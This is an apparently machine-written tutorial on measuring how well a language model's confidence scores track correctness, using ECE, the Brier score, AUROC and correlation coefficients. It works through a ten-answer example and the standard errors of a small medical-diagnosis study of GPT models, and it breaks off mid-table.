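# Checking a model's confidence against its correctness with correlation, AUROC and AUPRC

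## Confidence scores, correctness labels and the two things to check

In language model evaluation, a confidence score is a number that accompanies an answer and should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Evaluators compare these scores with a record of which answers were right, using several statistics: Pearson and Spearman correlation coefficients, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Correlation, AUROC and AUPRC measure whether right answers tend to have higher scores than wrong ones. ECE measures whether scores match accuracy, for example whether answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. The Brier score reflects both.

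A reader who wants these figures for a particular model will often have to compute them. The position paper *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine give results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none reports calibration, the match between confidence and the frequency of being right. The older GPT-4 report did, and it also documented how training on human feedback affected calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review also covers only what the developers published, and they may have measured more.

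### One score and one label per answer

All the measures use only two values for each answer $i$, a confidence score $c_i$ and a correctness label $y_i$. The label is 1 if a grader judged the answer right and 0 if the grader judged it wrong.

Confidence scores usually come from token-level, self-verbalized or consistency-level methods, the three types listed in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of confidence estimation in medical consultations.

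Token-level scores come from the model's own output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability that depends on the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Long answers would score low merely for being long, so evaluators often take the geometric mean instead:

$$c = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}$$

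Here $x$ is the text before the answer, $w_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $T$ is the number of tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.36 and a score of 0.6. The score is based on the probability that the model writes those words, which may differ from the probability that they are true. It also depends heavily on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, for five open models on four question sets. The mean token score was 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, but 0.149 after the question alone.

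Verbalized confidence is a score that the model states in its text, such as "90%". Kim and Kang prompted models for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. This method works without access to token probabilities, which some providers do not fully expose. But verbalized confidence also changes with factors unrelated to correctness. When Kim and Kang gave models a correct trivia answer in the data set's main spelling instead of another accepted spelling, stated confidence rose by 0.114 on average.

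For a consistency score, the evaluator asks the model the same question several times, sampling with some randomness, and measures how far the responses agree. If eight of ten responses name the same city, that city gets 0.8. The hard part is deciding which responses count as the same. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a second model to group ten responses per question by meaning. It first converts number words to digits because such models often fail to match "20" with "twenty".

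Confidence scores can also come from probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) train such probes in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. The formulas are the same for every source, but the results do not carry over, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse. A figure for "the model's calibration" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scores were used to compute it.

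Correctness labels are simpler than confidence scores for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers need a rule for what counts as right. The temperature-scaling paper counts an answer as right if it contains a reference answer word for word, and otherwise falls back on fuzzy string matching and then on word overlap. Sarfati and colleagues have a second language model decide, since string rules can fail on pairs like "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Essays and summaries can be partly right, so labelling them 0 or 1 requires a cut-off. Under any rule, the score and label have to describe the same answer. They don't if the score is the token probability of the reference answer but the label records whether the model's own answer was right.

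### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between the stated number and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image and text classifiers whose definitions later work on language models took over, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct. In symbols, a model has perfect calibration if

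$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0, 1].$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single wrong answer with a confidence of 0.8 is not evidence of bad calibration, because a well-calibrated model should get about one in five such answers wrong.

Discrimination is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would make a well-calibrated model underconfident but leave its discrimination unchanged.

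Either property can occur without the other. The temperature-scaling paper demonstrates this with just two answers, one wrong and one right:

| Score of the wrong answer | Score of the right answer | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | perfect: half the answers are right | none |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | poor: mean confidence 0.945, accuracy 0.50 | perfect |

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a user can learn from its scores only how often it errs, not which answers to double-check.

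Researchers disagree about whether discrimination or calibration deserves more attention. Yona and colleagues recommend that work on reducing false statements put discrimination first, because a system that withholds its doubtful answers must be able to identify them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard discrimination as the less interpretable and less useful property for deployment, where people and automated agents act on the confidence the model expresses. The two positions mostly concern different uses. Sorting answers into "show" and "withhold" requires only a good ranking, but deciding whether a 90% chance of being right is good enough for a drug dosage requires that answers given 90% confidence be right about 90% of the time.

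The term "calibration" can be misleading. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) uses it for whether a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones, which is discrimination. The paper defines the term and mentions the frequency sense too, but not every paper will. When a paper claims that a model is "well calibrated", it is worth checking which statistic the claim is based on.

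### Ten answers to compute on

A small invented data set is enough to work through every measure by hand. A model has answered ten questions, with these scores and labels:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

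Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 0.60. The mean confidence is 0.699, so the model is overconfident by about ten percentage points on average. The confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones fairly well, although answer 3 is wrong with a confidence of 0.90 and answer 8 is right with a confidence of only 0.50. Ten answers are far too few to judge a real model.

### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

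The definition of calibration refers to all answers with exactly the same confidence, and in the ten-answer example no two answers share one. Evaluators get round this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$ they compute the accuracy $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, which is the share of right answers in it, and the mean confidence $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. ECE is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ answers:

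$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width that include their upper edge but not their lower one, so that with five bins a score of exactly 0.80 belongs to the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. On the ten answers this gives:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
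| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| above 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 0.350 | 0.00 | 0.350 | 0.070 |
| above 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.550 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| above 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.750 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| above 0.8 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.9225 | 0.75 | 0.1725 | 0.069 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.199. That is about twice the overall gap of 0.099 between mean confidence and accuracy, because the model is underconfident in one bin and overconfident in three, and these errors do not cancel in ECE.

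A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence. In an example from *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), answers in the 50% bin are right only 40% of the time. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence, as with the bin around 0.75 in the table. Unlike ECE, the diagram shows the direction of the error. But as Guo and colleagues point out, it does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only two answers.

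ECE depends on the bins, so nobody can reproduce it without knowing their number and type. If the five bins include their lower edge instead of their upper one, the scores 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 each move up a bin and the ECE of the ten answers drops from 0.199 to 0.119. With ten bins instead of five, it rises to 0.311. Some researchers prefer bins with equal numbers of answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study of whether models can judge their own answers, uses such bins, and five of them give 0.211 here. These differences are large in large part because the sample is tiny. In Kim and Kang's experiments, with roughly 700 to 1,200 questions per setting, switching to another way of estimating ECE changed the difference between verbalized and token scores by only 0.005 to 0.027 on average.

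### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence score and correctness label:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and a model that is always fully confident and wrong scores 1. For the ten answers, the squared differences sum to 1.8251, so the Brier score is 0.183. Answer 3, which was wrong with a confidence of 0.90, contributes 0.81 of the sum, or 44%, because squaring gives confident errors more weight.

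The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the score for forecasts of rain. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. Suppose the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model gives a confidence of $c$. The expected squared difference between confidence and correctness is then $(c - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$. Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = q$, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the modern binary form. Old figures may therefore need halving before they are compared with new ones.

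ECE offers no such protection. Suppose the model gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.60, its overall accuracy. Its ECE would fall from 0.199 to 0, although the scores would no longer carry any information about individual answers. Its Brier score would get worse, from 0.183 to 0.24. The reason is that the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

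Resolution measures how much the chance of being right varies between answers with different scores, and is closely related to discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy $a$ and equals $a(1-a)$, or 0.24 for the ten answers. A constant score has zero resolution, so resolution does not lower its Brier score. Because the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, a lower score does not show which of them improved.

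### The question behind each measure

An evaluator who has the scores and labels in hand can put several different questions to them, and each calls for its own statistic:

- ECE: when the model's confidence is 80%, is it right about 80% of the time?
- Brier score: how far, in squared terms, are the confidence scores from what actually happened?
- Pearson and Spearman correlation: how closely do confidence and correctness rise together, along a straight line for Pearson or in rank order for Spearman?
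- AUROC: if one right and one wrong answer come up at random, how often does the right one have the higher score?
- AUPRC: when someone collects answers from the most confident downwards in search of right ones, or from the least confident upwards in search of errors, how much of the collection is what they were looking for?

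## How AUROC is computed and what it shows

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how well a score separates two groups at every cut-off. Engineers developed ROC analysis during the Second World War to evaluate radar, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s to study perception. In medicine, the groups are usually patients with and without a disease. When evaluators check a model's confidence, the groups are its right and wrong answers.

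### Drawing the curve

Suppose a system keeps every answer whose confidence is at or above a threshold and withholds the rest. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that it keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it keeps. If the threshold is above the highest confidence, the system keeps nothing and both rates are 0. As the threshold falls, both rates rise until the system keeps everything and both are 1. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis).

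In the ten-answer example, with six right answers and four wrong ones, lowering the threshold one score at a time gives:

| Threshold | Answer added | Label | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 0/4 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 2/6 | 0/4 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 2/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 1 | 3/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.70 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 0 | 5/6 | 2/4 |
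| 0.50 | 8 | 1 | 6/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.40 | 9 | 0 | 6/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 0 | 6/6 | 4/4 |

The curve is a staircase. Each right answer moves it up by 1/6 and each wrong answer moves it to the right by 1/4. The area under it therefore consists of four columns, one for each wrong answer, all 1/4 wide. Their heights are 2/6, 5/6, 6/6 and 6/6, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{6}{6} + \tfrac{6}{6}\right) = \tfrac{19}{24} \approx 0.792.$$

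If every right answer scored higher than every wrong one, the curve would go straight up and then straight across, and the area under it would be 1. If the scores were random, the curve would be close to the diagonal and the area would be about 0.5, because a threshold that keeps 20% of the right answers would also keep about 20% of the wrong ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher scores than right ones. Reversing the order of the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

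### Why the area is a share of pairs

The 24 in 19/24 is the number of ways to pair one of the six right answers with one of the four wrong ones. The 19 is the number of those pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. AUROC equals this fraction of pairs for any data set, and the columns show why.

Let $n_R$ be the number of right answers and $n_W$ the number of wrong ones, and assume for now that no two scores are equal. Each wrong answer $j$ adds a column of width $1/n_W$. By the time the threshold reaches that answer, the system has already kept exactly those right answers that score higher, so the height of the column is their number divided by $n_R$. Adding up the columns gives

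$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \frac{1}{n_W} \cdot \frac{\#\{i\ \text{right}: c_i > c_j\}}{n_R} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}}{n_R\, n_W}.$$

If a right and a wrong answer have the same score, the pair counts as half.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*. They compared it to a perception experiment in which an observer sees two stimuli, one with a signal and one with only noise, and has to pick the signal. AUROC predicts how often the observer would pick correctly, even if they only rated the stimuli one at a time.

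The count of correctly ranked pairs is also the statistic $U$ of the Mann-Whitney test (also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test), which tests whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. This gives a fast way to compute AUROC, because $U$ can be found without listing the pairs. With all the answers ranked from the lowest score to the highest, $U$ is the sum of the right answers' ranks minus $n_R(n_R+1)/2$, the smallest that sum could be. In the ten-answer example, the right answers have ranks 10, 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3, which sum to 40, and subtracting 21 leaves 19. The test also gives the probability of a result at least this high if the scores were unrelated to correctness. Of the 210 possible ways to place four wrong answers among ten ranks, 18 give 19 or more correctly ranked pairs, so that probability is about 9%.

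What counts as a high AUROC depends on the task. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found values from 0.77 to 0.88 for 523 models that label photographs, with a median of 0.85. They give a typical range of 0.6 to 0.75 for people judging their own answers in psychology experiments, but note that the comparison is somewhat unfair because the tasks differ.

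### What changes AUROC and what does not

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged. Halving all ten scores in the example raises the five-bin ECE from 0.199 to about 0.32 but leaves AUROC at 0.792, so a high AUROC is no evidence of good calibration. The scores don't need to be probabilities, since AUROC can be computed from any number that tends to be higher for right answers.

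Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, changes AUROC in some cases but not others. It divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, before they are converted to probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues say it doesn't change AUROC, which is true when each answer has a single score, such as the output of a correctness probe. But Galil and colleagues found that it often raised AUROC for image classifiers, and sometimes lowered it. This can happen because these models choose among many labels, and their confidence is the probability of the top label, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread.

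Changing the temperature can change which of two images has the higher confidence. For example, one image might have label probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, while another has 0.40 for its top label and 0.10 for each of six others. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The first image's confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.55, while the second's rises from 0.40 to 0.73 because each of its other labels is much less probable than its top label. If one image's top label is right and the other's is wrong, this change in order affects AUROC. The same can happen with multiple-choice questions when the confidence score is the probability of the chosen option.

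AUROC also does not depend directly on the ratio of right to wrong answers. If each of the four wrong answers in the example is replaced with five copies, accuracy falls from 60% to 23%, but AUROC is still 0.792, because 95 of the 120 pairs are in the correct order. With newly collected wrong answers instead of copies, AUROC would vary by chance, but its expected value would stay the same as long as their scores followed the same distribution. In practice, a harder set of questions often changes that distribution as well as the ratio.

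Every misranked pair lowers AUROC by the same amount, $1/(n_R n_W)$, wherever it is in the ranking. Beam (2023) demonstrates this in *Resolving power*, a study of how well different measures tell similar classifiers apart. In the ten-answer example, answer 3 is wrong and ranks just above answer 4, which is right. Swapping them raises AUROC to 20/24, or 0.833. Swapping answers 7 and 8 instead raises it by the same amount. But only the first swap helps someone who reads just the three most confident answers, because it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. The size of the gap between two confidence scores does not matter either. Answer 8 is right with a confidence of 0.50, and its misranked pairs with wrong answers at 0.90 and 0.60 count equally.

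A single badly ranked answer can still lower AUROC a lot, because it is in many pairs. In the example, answer 3 accounts for four of the five misranked pairs.

### Equal areas, different curves

AUROC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. It gives every false positive rate equal weight, including those at thresholds nobody would choose, such as one where a medical system shows 80% of its wrong answers.

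As a result, two models can have the same AUROC and suit different users. Suppose a second model also gets six of ten answers right and has the same 19 correctly ranked pairs, but in a different order:

| | Order from most to least confident (R = right, W = wrong) | AUROC | Accuracy of the top four | Accuracy after withholding the bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-answer example | R R W R R R W R W W | 0.792 | 75% | 75% |
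| Second model | R R R R W W R W R W | 0.792 | 100% | 62.5% |

The second model is better for a user who wants a few answers that are very likely to be right, while the original is better for a user who wants to show most answers and hold back only the worst. Their ROC curves cross, with the second model's curve higher at the left and the original's higher further to the right. If one model's curve were at least as high as the other's everywhere, that model would be at least as good for both users.

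Evaluators who know which part of the curve matters can compute the area under that part alone, called the partial AUROC. The average true positive rate up to a false positive rate of 1/4 is 0.33 for the original model and 0.67 for the second.

The statistician David Hand has made a more fundamental objection, which Beam summarizes. Choosing a threshold means deciding how much worse it is to show a wrong answer than to withhold a right one, so averaging over thresholds means averaging over many such ratios. If users always choose the best threshold for their ratio, the weight of each ratio in the average depends on the model's own scores. Comparing two models by AUROC then in effect weights errors differently for each model. Hand considers this incoherent, because how bad an error is depends on the task, not the model. Defenders of AUROC reply that it has a consistent meaning if thresholds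 are drawn at random from the observed scores, because the expected loss is then a linear function of AUROC. The two sides disagree largely about whether to assume that users pick the best threshold. Their dispute does not affect the pair interpretation, which doesn't depend on how bad each error is.

### How precise an AUROC is

An AUROC from a sample is an estimate, and another set of questions would give a somewhat different figure. The pairs can't serve as independent observations, because each answer belongs to many of them. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that takes the overlap into account. With $A$ for the AUROC and right answers as the positive class, it is

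$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_R-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_W-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_R\, n_W}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random right answers both score higher than one random wrong answer. $Q_2$ is the chance that one random right answer scores higher than two random wrong ones. It is possible to estimate both from the individual scores, but readers of a published paper often have only the AUROC. For that case Hanley and McNeil offer the approximations

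$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A},$$

which are exact if the scores in both groups follow exponential distributions. They tried the method on one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal. Calculated directly from the ratings, the standard error was 0.032. The approximations, applied to the area under a smoothed curve, gave 0.031.

For the ten-answer example, the approximate standard error is 0.148. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.50 to 1.08, although AUROC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil warn that when the true area is close to 1 and few pairs are misranked, the estimates are skewed towards 0.5, so a symmetric interval describes them poorly.

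Evaluators who have the individual scores can use the DeLong method, which makes no assumption about distributions. Its formula, as given in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018), adds one term for each group:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{s_R^2}{n_R} + \frac{s_W^2}{n_W}$$

The term $s_R^2$ is the variance, across right answers, of the share of wrong answers that score lower than each one. Similarly, $s_W^2$ is the variance, across wrong answers, of the share of right answers that score higher than each one. The ten answers give a standard error of 0.175. The four wrong answers account for 81% of its square, partly because there are fewer of them and partly because answer 3 is so far out of place.

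To keep the interval below 1, evaluators can calculate it for $\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$ and convert the endpoints back. For the ten answers, this gives an interval of 0.32 to 0.97, which is too wide to be useful. In the simulations of *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022), the same combination of methods produced accurate intervals with as few as 63 cases in total.

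### A medical study with seven errors

A small study of medical diagnosis shows what these standard errors mean in practice. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) asked models to decide whether an invented patient had probable Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive impairment from depression, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each of the 45 case descriptions had three prompt versions, for 135 trials. In 27 of these the evidence was deliberately inconclusive, so no answer could count as right, which left 108 trials with a correctness label.

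The main model, gpt-4.1-nano, got 101 of the 108 trials right (93.5%) and 7 wrong. Its AUROC was 0.876. Nazzal calls this AUROC2, a psychology term for an AUROC that measures confidence in one's own answers rather than the ability to tell two diagnoses apart.

The Hanley-McNeil approximation gives a standard error of 0.048 if right answers are the positive class and 0.086 if wrong answers are. The AUROC is the same either way, and the standard error would be too if $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ were computed from the data. The approximate formulas for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ treat the two classes differently, and the difference is large here because one class has 101 answers and the other has 7. Treating all 707 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.012, which is far too small.

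Collecting more right answers would hardly help. Holding AUROC at 0.876 and changing only the numbers gives:

| Right answers | Wrong answers | SE, right answers as positive class | SE, wrong answers as positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 7 | 0.048 | 0.086 |
| 202 | 7 | 0.045 | 0.086 |
| unlimited | 7 | 0.041 | 0.085 |
| 101 | 14 | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| 54 | 54 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The size of the smaller class limits how precise an AUROC can be. Adding seven errors reduces the standard error more than adding any number of right answers. When accuracy is high, the number of errors is therefore a better guide to an AUROC's precision than the number of questions.

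Even these standard errors are probably too small, because they assume independent trials and each vignette appears three times. If the model gets a vignette wrong in one prompt version, it may well get it wrong in the others. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* gives the same caution about medical images, where one patient may contribute several lesions. In Nazzal's results by condition, five of the seven errors fall in one group of three vignettes and two in another. The errors therefore come from three to five different vignettes, which is very little evidence about how the model behaves when it is wrong.

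*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives a correction for proportions such as accuracy, which provides a rough idea of the effect. It multiplies the variance by about $1 + \rho(B-1)$, where $B$ is the number of trials per group and $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. With three prompts per vignette, the standard error would be 41% larger if $\rho = 0.5$, and 73% larger if all three prompts always gave the same result.

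A bootstrap over vignettes doesn't require a guess at $\rho$. The evaluator draws 36 vignettes at random, with replacement, from the 36 with a right answer, so some repeat and others are left out. The evaluator keeps all three trials of each vignette drawn, computes AUROC, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. Sarfati and colleagues resample whole questions because each of their questions has several sampled answers. In Anglin's simulations with about three texts per person, intervals from a bootstrap that ignored the grouping contained the true value about 92% of the time instead of 95%. Resampling whole people, with a small adjustment for extreme proportions, brought this close to 95%. Those simulations concerned proportions, not AUROC, but the reason for resampling whole groups is the same.

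However, the bootstrap can't make up for having too few errors. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a study of credit scoring with very few defaults, points out that a group needs at least seven members before 1,000 different resamples of it are possible. A group of five vignettes allows 126, and a group of three allows only 10. In Nazzal's study, between 0.5% and 4% of the resamples would contain no errors, so they would have no AUROC.

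### Comparing the GPT models

Nazzal repeated the test with four other OpenAI models. The numbers of errors below follow from the reported accuracies, and the standard errors are Hanley-McNeil approximations with each class in turn as the positive one:

| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 108 trials | AUROC | Approximate SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 | 0.04 or 0.08 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 | 0.05 or 0.09 |
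| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 | 0.09 or 0.14 |
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 | 0.06 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined | – |

The figures for gpt-4.1-nano differ slightly from those in the main analysis, which has one more error and an AUROC of 0.876. The paper does not explain the difference.

Nazzal concludes that newer or nominally stronger models did not necessarily have better discrimination, and calls the comparison exploratory. The evidence for any order among the top three is weak. Nazzal highlights that gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate than gpt-4.1-nano but had a lower AUROC, but this result depends on four errors by one model and six by the other. If the models' results are treated as independent, no two of the top three differ by more than 1.4 standard errors, even using the smaller standard errors. The gap between gpt-5 and gpt-5-nano is more convincing, at 2.8 standard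 errors using the larger ones, although the repeated prompts weaken that evidence too.

Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true areas of 0.825 and 0.90, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, requires 176 cases of each class per curve. Their calculation assumes different cases for each curve. When models answer the same questions, a paired comparison needs fewer cases, but almost certainly more than four or six errors.

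gpt-5.5 has no AUROC value because it answered every question correctly. With no wrong answers there are no right-wrong pairs, and the formula divides zero by zero. The missing value doesn't indicate a problem with the model's confidence, which still varied with the strength of the evidence and the completeness of the information. Other measures can still be calculated, including its Brier score of 0.063 and its mean confidence of 78.6%, which was about 21 percentage points too low for a model that was always right. Measuring its discrimination would require questions that it sometimes gets wrong, and Nazzal suggests harder cases near the boundary between the two diagnoses. The alternative is a much larger test, since a model that is right 99% of the time needs about 5,000 questions to produce 50 errors.

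## Pearson and Spearman correlation between confidence and correctness

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's $r$ uses the values themselves and reaches 1 only if all the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's $\rho$ (rho) is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks, with tied values sharing their average rank, so only order matters. Correctness labels are either 0 or 1, which limits what either coefficient can show about confidence scores. Both are better suited to graded targets, such as the share of a model's repeated attempts at a question that are correct.

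### Pearson's r as a gap between two averages

Pearson's $r$ is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. When one of them is a 0/1 label, this simplifies. The standard deviation of the label is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is accuracy. The covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the mean confidence of right answers, $\bar c_R$, and that of wrong answers, $\bar c_W$. With $s_c$ for the standard deviation of all the confidence scores,

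$$r = \frac{(\bar c_R - \bar c_W)\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{s_c}.$$

Statisticians call this the point-biserial correlation, but it is the ordinary Pearson coefficient and any software for Pearson's $r$ will compute it.

In the ten-answer example, right answers have a mean confidence of 0.798 and wrong ones 0.550, a gap of 0.248. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.228, and $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}$ is 0.490, so the Pearson correlation is $r = 0.248 \times 0.490 / 0.228 = 0.534$.

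Replacing each confidence score $c$ with the straight-line correction $a + bc$ that minimizes the Brier score would bring the Brier score to $p(1-p)(1-r^2)$. For the ten answers, that is 0.172, compared with 0.183 for the original scores and 0.24 for a constant confidence of 0.60. The correction removes any overconfidence that a straight line can fix, so $r$ does not measure how much of it the original scores had.

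Testing whether $r$ differs from zero is the same as using a two-sample $t$-test to compare the mean confidence of right and wrong answers. For the ten answers, the p-value is 0.11.

The formula also contains accuracy, so $r$ changes with the proportion of correct answers. Replacing each of the four wrong answers with five copies leaves AUROC at 0.792 but lowers $r$ from 0.534 to 0.436.

### Spacing and order

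Raising all ten scores to the fourth power keeps their order but changes their spacing. The highest score drops only from 0.99 to 0.96, while 0.60 drops to 0.13 and 0.30 to 0.01. The gap between the two means grows by 19%, but the standard deviation grows by 44%, so $r$ falls to 0.444. Spearman's $\rho$ stays at 0.497 and AUROC at 0.792. Taking logarithms instead raises $r$ to 0.558 and also leaves $\rho$ and AUROC unchanged.

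Evaluators make such changes in practice. If every answer is four tokens long and its score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, raising the score to the fourth power gives the probability of the whole answer. Some evaluators would use the logarithm of that probability, which has the same $r$ as the logarithm of the geometric mean. Anyone who reports Pearson's $r$ for token scores therefore needs to say which version they used.

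The spacing between scores matters if users will read 0.99 and 0.90 as different chances of being right, but not if the scores only serve to sort answers. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) do not assume that risk rises linearly with uncertainty, so they accept only rank-based measures, of which AUROC is the most common.

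### How Spearman's rho follows from AUROC

With a right-or-wrong label and no tied confidence scores, Spearman's $\rho$ adds no information beyond AUROC and accuracy. The labels have only two ranks, one shared by all the wrong answers and one by all the right ones, so using ranks instead of labels does not change the correlation. The two-group formula therefore gives $\rho$ once the confidence scores are replaced with their ranks from 1 (lowest) to $n$.

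The standard deviation of the ranks 1 to $n$ is $\sqrt{(n^2-1)/12}$. The gap between the two mean ranks comes from counting pairs. Write $A$ for AUROC, the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. On average, a right answer outranks $A\,n_W$ wrong answers, and its mean rank is that number plus $(n_R+1)/2$, the mean rank of the right answers among themselves. In the same way, the mean rank of a wrong answer is $(1-A)\,n_R + (n_W+1)/2$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

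$$\bar R_R - \bar R_W = \frac{n\,(2A-1)}{2}.$$

Putting both results into the two-group formula gives

$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}\;(2A-1)\;\frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2-1}}.$$

The last factor is 1.005 for ten answers and practically 1 for a hundred. For the ten-answer example, $\sqrt{0.72} \times 0.583 \times 1.005 = 0.497$. Calculating the correlation directly from the ranks gives the same result, using mean ranks of 6.67 for correct answers and 3.75 for incorrect ones, and a standard deviation of 2.87 across all ranks.

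Since $2A-1$ cannot exceed 1, the first factor is a ceiling on $\rho$ that depends only on accuracy:

| Accuracy | ρ with perfect ranking | ρ with an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
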